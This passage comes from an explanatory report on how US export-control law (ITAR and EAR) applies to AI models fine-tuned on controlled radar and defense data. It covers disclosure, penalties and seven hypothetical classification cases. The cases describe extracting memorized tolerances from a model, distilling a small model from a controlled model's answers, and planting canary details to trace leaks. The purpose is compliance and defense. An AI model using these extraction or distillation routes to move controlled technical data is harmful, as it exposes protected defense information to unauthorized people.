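A clause that bars users from submitting controlled data helps the lab show that it did not invite the data, and gives it grounds to close the account. The clause doesn't undo a past release or address answers the model produces without controlled input. For a government cloud, the contract should specify who may administer the service, where the data and weights stay, whether the provider keeps prompts for abuse monitoring, and who reviews them. A foreign reviewer who reads a flagged prompt containing a controlled drawing has received technical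 data.

#### The labs' own data and staff

Labs also need some sensitive knowledge to test whether their models give dangerous answers. One way to limit the risk is for the government to keep the secret information itself. When Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for nuclear weapons questions, the agency provided a list of warning signs that the company's technical staff were allowed to see. Anthropic then generated artificial conversations from the list to test the filter.

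For general models, the law firm Steptoe suggests selecting training data, erasing particular concepts from the model, filtering answers and monitoring prompts, but it acknowledges that developers often cannot predict what a model will produce. For models meant to produce controlled content, such as a radar-repair assistant, the firm recommends checking whether each user is a US person.

A lab's foreign researchers can usually work on a general model's weights without a license if the weights fall into EAR99. The June 2026 order to Anthropic made this less certain because it covered the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to find every internal tool that calls a restricted model, including tools that select the newest model automatically or fall back to another when one fails. It also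 recommends that customers record when they cut off access and what replaced the model. A lab could similarly prepare by recording which staff accounts can access each set of weights.

### Getting an official answer

A contractor that is unsure about its model has four ways to ask the government, and each answers a different question.

| Request | What it decides | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|
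| Commodity jurisdiction, to DDTC | Whether the model is on the Munitions List | Preliminary response in 10 working days; faster handling on request after 45 days |
| Advisory opinion, from DDTC | How an ITAR provision applies to an activity | None |
| Classification, from BIS | Which ECCN covers the model | 14 days |
| Advisory opinion, from BIS | How the EAR apply to a situation | 30 days |

A contractor with a military radar model should normally file a commodity jurisdiction request with DDTC before seeking a BIS classification, because a BIS classification does not establish that the model is outside the ITAR. The contractor can file without being registered with DDTC. The form covers the item's design history, uses and sales, so the contractor should attach the training record. If DDTC rules that the model belongs under the EAR, the contractor can ask BIS for the ECCN.

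The contractor has to decide whether to submit the adapter alone or the merged file. Submitting only the adapter lets DDTC assess the military material separately from the public base model, whereas submitting the merged file invites a ruling on a large model that is mostly someone else's work. The request should also describe expected changes. If DDTC rules on an adapter trained on 4,000 files and the company later adds 3,000 missile drawings to the training data, the adapter no longer matches the one DDTC reviewed.

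An advisory opinion is more suitable for questions about conduct, such as whether letting Dutch technicians query the assistant is a defense service. Leeds (2026), in *Advisory Opinions From DDTC*, explains that the company should treat the response as binding on itself, even though it does not bind the agency. The company needs new information to ask for reconsideration. Complex questions take longer to answer, and one about fine-tuning is unlikely to be simple. If the company wants to know whether DDTC would approve an export, Leeds notes that the agency prefers a license application, which leads either to a license or to guidance on why one was not granted.

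The official time limits for license decisions are a poor guide to the actual wait. IAPS cites an April 2026 survey in which exporters reported longer delays and less transparency in BIS licensing, and BIS's head told Congress in July that the bureau was examining licenses more closely. A contractor should plan to restrict the model to US persons for months.

Rulings on other companies' products offer limited help. DDTC publishes brief results of commodity jurisdiction requests, with the product's name, its maker and the outcome, but not the agency's reasoning. If DDTC placed an AI assistant on the Munitions List, other companies could not tell from the published result whether the decision rested on the training data, the assistant's purpose or the extraction tests. BIS publishes some advisory opinions, such as those on cloud computing, but generally keeps classification requests confidential.

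### Disclosing a violation

Despite these precautions, a contractor may find out that a foreign labeler opened radar drawings months earlier. The company should first stop the access and preserve the logs. It then has to decide whether to tell the government.

DDTC strongly encourages voluntary disclosure and may reduce a penalty because of it. The company should send a first notice immediately after it discovers a violation, and a full account within 60 days. The account covers what happened, why, which people and items were involved, and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it reaches DDTC before the government learns of substantially the same facts from another source.

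The ITAR require anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer to China or another prohibited country to inform DDTC immediately. Because the State Department counts former citizenships, releasing technical data to a Dutch engineer who was once a Chinese citizen can trigger this duty, even within the United States.

BIS guidelines also encourage companies to disclose their own violations. If a company does so and the case is not egregious, the starting penalty is no more than half the value of the transaction. Deliberately deciding not to disclose a significant violation can count against the company. BIS accepts a short report for minor or technical violations but expects a full account of serious ones, normally within 180 days of the first notice.

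A contractor has more trouble deciding what to disclose when a model is involved. It can count the three drawings the labeler opened, but if it also sent the adapter to a Dutch server, it may not know whether that was a controlled export. The prudent approach is to describe the transfer, explain why the adapter's status is uncertain and attach the test results. Waiting for DDTC to rule on the adapter before disclosing would risk losing credit for a voluntary disclosure. Under the EAR, the company must also stop maintaining or updating an item it knows was exported illegally, unless BIS gives permission, so it could not keep sending new checkpoints to that server in the meantime.

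A contractor hit by an outside attack may have to report it to the Defense Department within 72 hours, whether or not it also makes an export disclosure. In August 2026, IEH Corporation, which makes connectors used in the Patriot missile system, disclosed that an intruder had entered an employee's email account. According to Secureframe, the intruder could have reached engineering documents and potentially export-controlled information, though IEH found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

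### Penalties and enforcement

As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the ITAR is $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is more than three times the EAR's, but the criminal maximums are the same. DDTC can also bar a company from ITAR exports, which may be worse than the fine for a defense contractor.

Each release can count as a separate violation, so the labeler's three drawings could cost up to $3.8 million. Actual settlements are usually far below the maximum. In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over 199 alleged violations, and RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750. Both paid roughly $260,000 per alleged violation, about a fifth of the maximum. DDTC let both companies put part of the money toward improving their compliance.

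Boeing's alleged violations included employees in China downloading technical data from a company document library. RTX's stemmed partly from misclassified products, whose drawings went to people who should not have had them. An AI assistant connected to the same library, or trained on the same drawings, could repeat either mistake much faster. Civil liability would be the same whether a person or a program sent the file.

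Inaccurate cybersecurity assessments can also create liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly bills the government while misrepresenting its compliance can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. McGuireWoods (2026) warns that the CMMC pause did not change this liability.

In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to resolve allegations that it had billed the Navy without meeting required security controls. Government assessors had scored it at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, where 110 means every requirement is met. The radar contractor takes on the same risk when it affirms its own compliance. If it leaves the training servers out of its assessment because it thinks of the project as an experiment, its affirmation may be false even if no foreign person ever sees a drawing.

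## The tests applied to seven cases

No agency has ruled on a model fine-tuned on controlled data, so the conclusions below are inferences from the regulations, the extraction experiments and lawyers' published views. A company could not cite them to DDTC or BIS as authority, but they show which fact about a model matters most and when an official ruling is worth waiting for.

### The order of the questions

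A company can classify a fine-tuned model by answering five questions:

1. Was any of the training information controlled?
2. Did the company build the model to do a job for an item on a control list?
3. Can someone who holds the model learn controlled information from it that the base model does not reliably give?
4. Does a control-list entry or a government letter name the model?
5. Who will receive the weights, and who will read the answers?

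The weights are controlled if the model does a listed job or if controlled information can be recovered from it. Training on controlled data is not enough by itself, but it obliges the company to test the model carefully. A control-list entry or government letter covering the model applies regardless of the other answers. Whether the company needs permission to share the weights depends on who will receive them.

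Classified training data is an exception, because using it in development can be enough to put a product on the Munitions List, while no such rule exists for unclassified drawings. The list's electronics category, Category XI, covers any part, component or system that "is being developed using classified information", according to eCFR. If a company tunes a radar processor's model on classified recordings, that puts the processor on the list, even if nobody can recover the recordings from the model. The entry names hardware and systems, so it fits the processor better than a weights file alone.

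The company should also check the lists in the order set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*. Exporters start with the Munitions List and stop there if it describes the item. If it doesn't, they check the 600 series, then the rest of the Commerce list, and classify the item as EAR99 if neither describes it. A model that serves both an ITAR radar and a Commerce-controlled camera therefore belongs under the ITAR.

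Letters can change a model's status fastest. Commerce lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A company should record the date it checked a model's status.

The table's ITAR column assumes that the model serves an item on the Munitions List. The EAR column assumes that the item is in ECCN 3A611, Commerce's entry for military electronics. Only one column can apply to a given model.

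| Model | Weights controlled under the ITAR? | Weights controlled under the EAR? | How sure a careful lawyer could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Radar model that repeats its documents | Yes | Yes | Very |
| 2. The same model with differential privacy | Probably | Probably not | Not very |
| 3. Model tuned on CUI that is not export-controlled | No | No, EAR99 | Very, if the files were sorted well |
| 4. Target classifier | Yes | Probably | Very under the ITAR, fairly under the EAR |
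| 5. Untouched model that retrieves drawings | No | No | Very |
| 6. Model tuned on public papers | Probably not | Probably not | Least of all |
| 7. Small model trained on the first model's answers | Yes | Yes, if it gives the figures | Fairly |

### Case 1: the radar model that repeats its documents

Suppose the contractor makes fifty passes over its drawings and then asks the model plain questions about 200 tolerances. The fine-tuned model gets 170 right and the base model gets 9. The Dutch engineer could learn most of the part's dimensions in an afternoon, so the case can be decided on recoverable information.

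The model's purpose supports the same result, since it exists to help people repair a listed part. A lawyer who doubted one argument could rely on the other and advise the contractor in writing to treat the weights like the drawings. The lawyer could not predict whether DDTC would call the weights information or software, but under the ITAR the engineer needs authorization for a copy either way.

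If the part is in 3A611, the contractor may not need to apply for a license. BIS (2014) made military electronics technology eligible for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers exports to close allies. The exporter gives the recipient information about the item and gets a written commitment to follow the rules. One commitment can cover any number of products, and the exporter doesn't have to send it to the government in advance. For a few sensitive components, STA covers only build-to-print technology, so it would not cover a model that also explains why a tolerance is so tight.

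The answer would be different if the part were an electrical connector. BIS put many connectors designed for military electronics in paragraph 3A611.y, even when the equipment they go into is on the Munitions List. That paragraph carries mainly anti-terrorism controls, which don't apply to the Netherlands, so the contractor could probably give the engineer the connector's drawings and a model trained on them without a license.

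### Case 2: the same model with differential privacy

Now suppose the contractor trains with differential privacy at ε = 1 for each document. An engineer who guessed among the fifty common tolerances would be right about 2 percent of the time. If the true figure appears in only one drawing, training on that drawing can raise the engineer's chance to at most 5.4 percent, ignoring the small allowance δ. The limit holds however many questions the engineer asks, because it applies to any use of the weights.

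The limit is about 15 percent if the figure appears in two documents and 40 percent if it appears in three. With four, this multiplication gives more than 100 percent, so it sets no useful limit. A tighter calculation would still show some protection, but too little to rely on. Assembly notes often repeat dimensions from drawings, so the contractor should count the repeats before relying on the guarantee.

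If the contractor removes the repeats and nobody can recover a tolerance, the outcome depends on the model's purpose, and the two regimes give different answers. The ITAR cover software "directly related" to a defense article, even if it contains no controlled information. This model still helps technicians repair a listed part, so it is probably controlled. The contractor would have a less useful model and would still have to keep it from the Dutch engineer.

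Under the EAR, the result depends on whether BIS treats weights as technology or software. Weights treated as technology are controlled only if they contain information "required" for the part. In its 2014 rule, BIS stated that 3E611, the technology entry for military electronics, does not cover technology that is not "required", even if it is used to service a listed system. A model that has learned only how repair notes are worded would fall outside that entry. Weights treated as software could fall under 3D611, which covers software specially designed for military electronics.

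A careful lawyer would not sign an opinion on this model and would instead file a commodity jurisdiction request, attaching ε and the count of repeated figures. The lawyer could be much more confident if the contractor had used the same method to train a model that only tidies the layout of parts lists, because that model would have no listed function and neither regime would control it.

### Case 3: a model tuned on CUI that is not export-controlled

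A contractor processes travel claims for a Navy office and tunes a model on 6,000 of them to catch errors. The claims contain home addresses and bank details, which the contractor must protect as CUI. They contain no controlled technical information, since a travel claim isn't needed to design, make or repair a weapon, so tuning on them does not make the model export-controlled. The model could repeat every claim word for word without revealing technical data, though doing so would be a serious privacy failure.

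The ITAR do not apply to these weights. The EAR do, because the weights are an unpublished American item. The weights are almost certainly EAR99, but BIS notes that EAR99 items can need a license for a prohibited user, use or destination. The contractor could send the file to Amsterdam without an export license but would need one to send it to Havana. It might still have to keep the file from its Dutch engineer, because the Navy contract or the CUI rules may limit who can see the claims.

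The lawyer's confidence depends on how well someone checked the attachments. Suppose one claim includes a trip report describing how a team repaired a fault in a listed radar, which is technical data. The experiments with planted phrases showed that a phrase that appears once in the training data can leave a strong trace in the model, so the contractor would have to ask the model about the repair. If the model gave the repair steps, that one file in 6,000 would make the weights controlled.

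### Case 4: a target classifier that can reproduce no document

The fighter radar classifier described earlier outputs only the probabilities of twelve aircraft types. No one can extract a document from it, so the case depends only on its purpose, which is easy to judge under the Munitions List. Category XI lists radars that can "recognize a specific platform type without cooperative action of the target platform", meaning without the aircraft's help. The weights perform this recognition, and the category also covers technical data directly related to such a radar.

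Friling Law thinks AI for identifying targets is unlikely to count as commercially separable from the weapon. A lawyer could be as confident in this verdict as in the one on the model that repeats its training documents.

The entry does not use the phrase "specially designed", so a developer cannot keep such a radar off the list just by proving that it was intended for civil customers. If the airport company whose network separates birds from drones upgraded its radar to identify aircraft types from their echoes, the wording of the entry would appear to cover the radar itself.

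Funding can have a similar effect. Category XI covers developmental electronic systems that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later. It excludes systems that are already in production, that DDTC has placed under the EAR, or that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. A civil company that accepts defense money for a classifier should make sure the contract identifies the classifier as being for both uses.

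If the radar were military but not on the Munitions List, it would probably fall under 3A611, and the classifier under 3D611. BIS chose the phrase "specially designed" for 3D611 to keep dual-use software out of the 600 series, but a network built for one military radar is not dual-use. The conclusion is slightly less certain here because the EAR's definition of software fits weights alone poorly.

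One Commerce entry did mention neural networks. BIS (2020) used ECCN 0D521, an existing entry for software under temporary control, to cover certain software that trains networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporting it to any country except Canada required a license. The listing covers a package with a graphical interface for choosing training examples, so it would not cover the finished weights alone. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software was due to become EAR99 on January 6, 2023 unless BIS renewed or reclassified it. The entry was still printed there in June 2026, so a company that makes such a tool should ask BIS about its status.

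The classifier would probably be uncontrolled if it served an airport display that identified aircraft from their transponders, which broadcast each aircraft's identity. A note in Category XI excludes radar systems that need transponders to meet the listed criteria, so the weights would not relate to any defense article.

### Case 5: an untouched model that retrieves controlled files

The contractor downloads an open-weight model, leaves it unchanged and connects it to a searchable index of its own 2,500 radar drawings and notes. It can prove the model is unchanged by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the developer's. If the codes match, the contractor's copy is identical to the one anyone can download. A lawyer could be more confident in this verdict than in those for the other six cases.

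The Dutch engineer may take a copy of the model home but needs authorization to search the drawings or to see answers that quote them. The regimes differ on some other answers. A commenter on the 2014 rule asked about repairing an ordinary network switch inside a military system. BIS replied that 3E611 covers only technology required for the military items, even if people use other technology to service the same network. The engineer could therefore read the assistant's advice on the switch without a license under 3E611. The ITAR do not define "required", so a contractor with a Munitions List radar has less assurance about similar answers.

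The ITAR might also cover the program around the model. If the contractor writes detailed instructions and templates that turn a general chatbot into a radar-repair assistant, those files could be support software for repair. The contractor should keep them separate from the public model and restrict access to them.

The model itself would lose its uncontrolled status if the contractor started tuning it on its own best answers. A staff member might turn on a feature that saves highly rated replies and retrains the model on them every month, without thinking of this as an export decision. After a few months the weights could contain the tolerances, as in Case 1.

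### Case 6: a model tuned on public papers

A materials laboratory fine-tunes a model on 20,000 journal papers about alloys and coatings to help engineers choose materials for any product. An expert asks a series of careful questions, and the model combines information from the papers into a working process for making a listed military part, though no single paper contains that process.

The training data was public and the model has no listed function. Whether the weights "reveal" technical data is less clear. The ITAR do not limit that word to information that someone put into the item, so a strict official could conclude that they do. But the same reading would cover the leading chatbots, which also produced likely technical data in the tests described in Just Security, and State has not treated those models as defense articles. The better view is that the weights are uncontrolled but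 a given answer may be controlled, so the outcome depends on who reads it.

This means the laboratory could give the Dutch engineer the whole model, and the engineer could then generate the process at home. But if the laboratory ran the model on its own server and sent the engineer the same answer, it might have made an unlicensed export. A rule that favors handing over the model is hard to defend, and an agency might avoid that result by controlling the weights after all. A careful lawyer would therefore give no firm opinion on the model, but could recommend that the laboratory filter questions about listed parts and keep a record of the answers.

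The ITAR are stricter here than the EAR because papers posted only on websites might not count as public domain and the ITAR do not define "required."

Suppose a retired radar engineer now corrects 300 of the model's answers from memory, and the laboratory trains on the corrections. The corrections may contain unpublished details of military parts. If a user can extract those details from the model, the weights are controlled, even though the other 20,000 documents are public.

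### Case 7: a small model trained on the first model's answers

Suppose the contractor gives its Dutch partner access to the radar model from Case 1, under an agreement that State has approved for repair work. The partner, whose staff never see a drawing, sends the model 50,000 questions and trains a much smaller model on the replies.

The small model's training data is still controlled, because every reply that contains a true tolerance is technical data. That does not settle whether the new weights are controlled, so they need a separate test. The large model got 170 of the 200 tolerances right. If the small one retains four-fifths of those, it gets 136 right, which is plenty for an engineer who wants to make the part. The tester should compare its answers with the drawings rather than the large model's replies, since the small model will also have learned the large model's mistakes.

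Recoverable information and purpose both suggest that the ITAR control the model. Training a new model probably goes beyond the repair work that State approved. If the partner sends the file to a customer in Brazil, that is also a reexport, the ITAR's term for sending a defense article from one foreign country to another. BIS noted in 2014 that the ITAR have no equivalent of the EAR's de minimis rule, so the amount of American information in the model does not matter.

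Under the EAR, the partner could argue that the controlled American content is worth less than 25 percent of the model. That argument is weak if the model gives the tolerances in response to plain questions, because those figures are still American technology wherever the file goes. The argument is stronger if the small model learned mostly general repair advice.

A lawyer could be fairly confident about a small model that outputs the figures. If it output none, the State Department's claim over weights that a Dutch company trained in the Netherlands would rest mainly on the agreement's terms and the model's purpose.

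The contractor might also never learn that the small model exists. SIPRI notes that authorities see far less of software and technology transfers than of shipments of goods, and need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove violations. The contractor can make a violation easier to prove by planting an invented detail, such as the fixture code 4827, in its training files. If the partner's model gives the code when asked, its training data almost certainly came from the contractor.

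If the partner had used the radar model only to translate office emails and had trained the small model on those translations, the small model would be uncontrolled. The translations would contain no technical data, and translation is not a listed job. The partner should still test the small model by prompting it for a few tolerances before sharing it.
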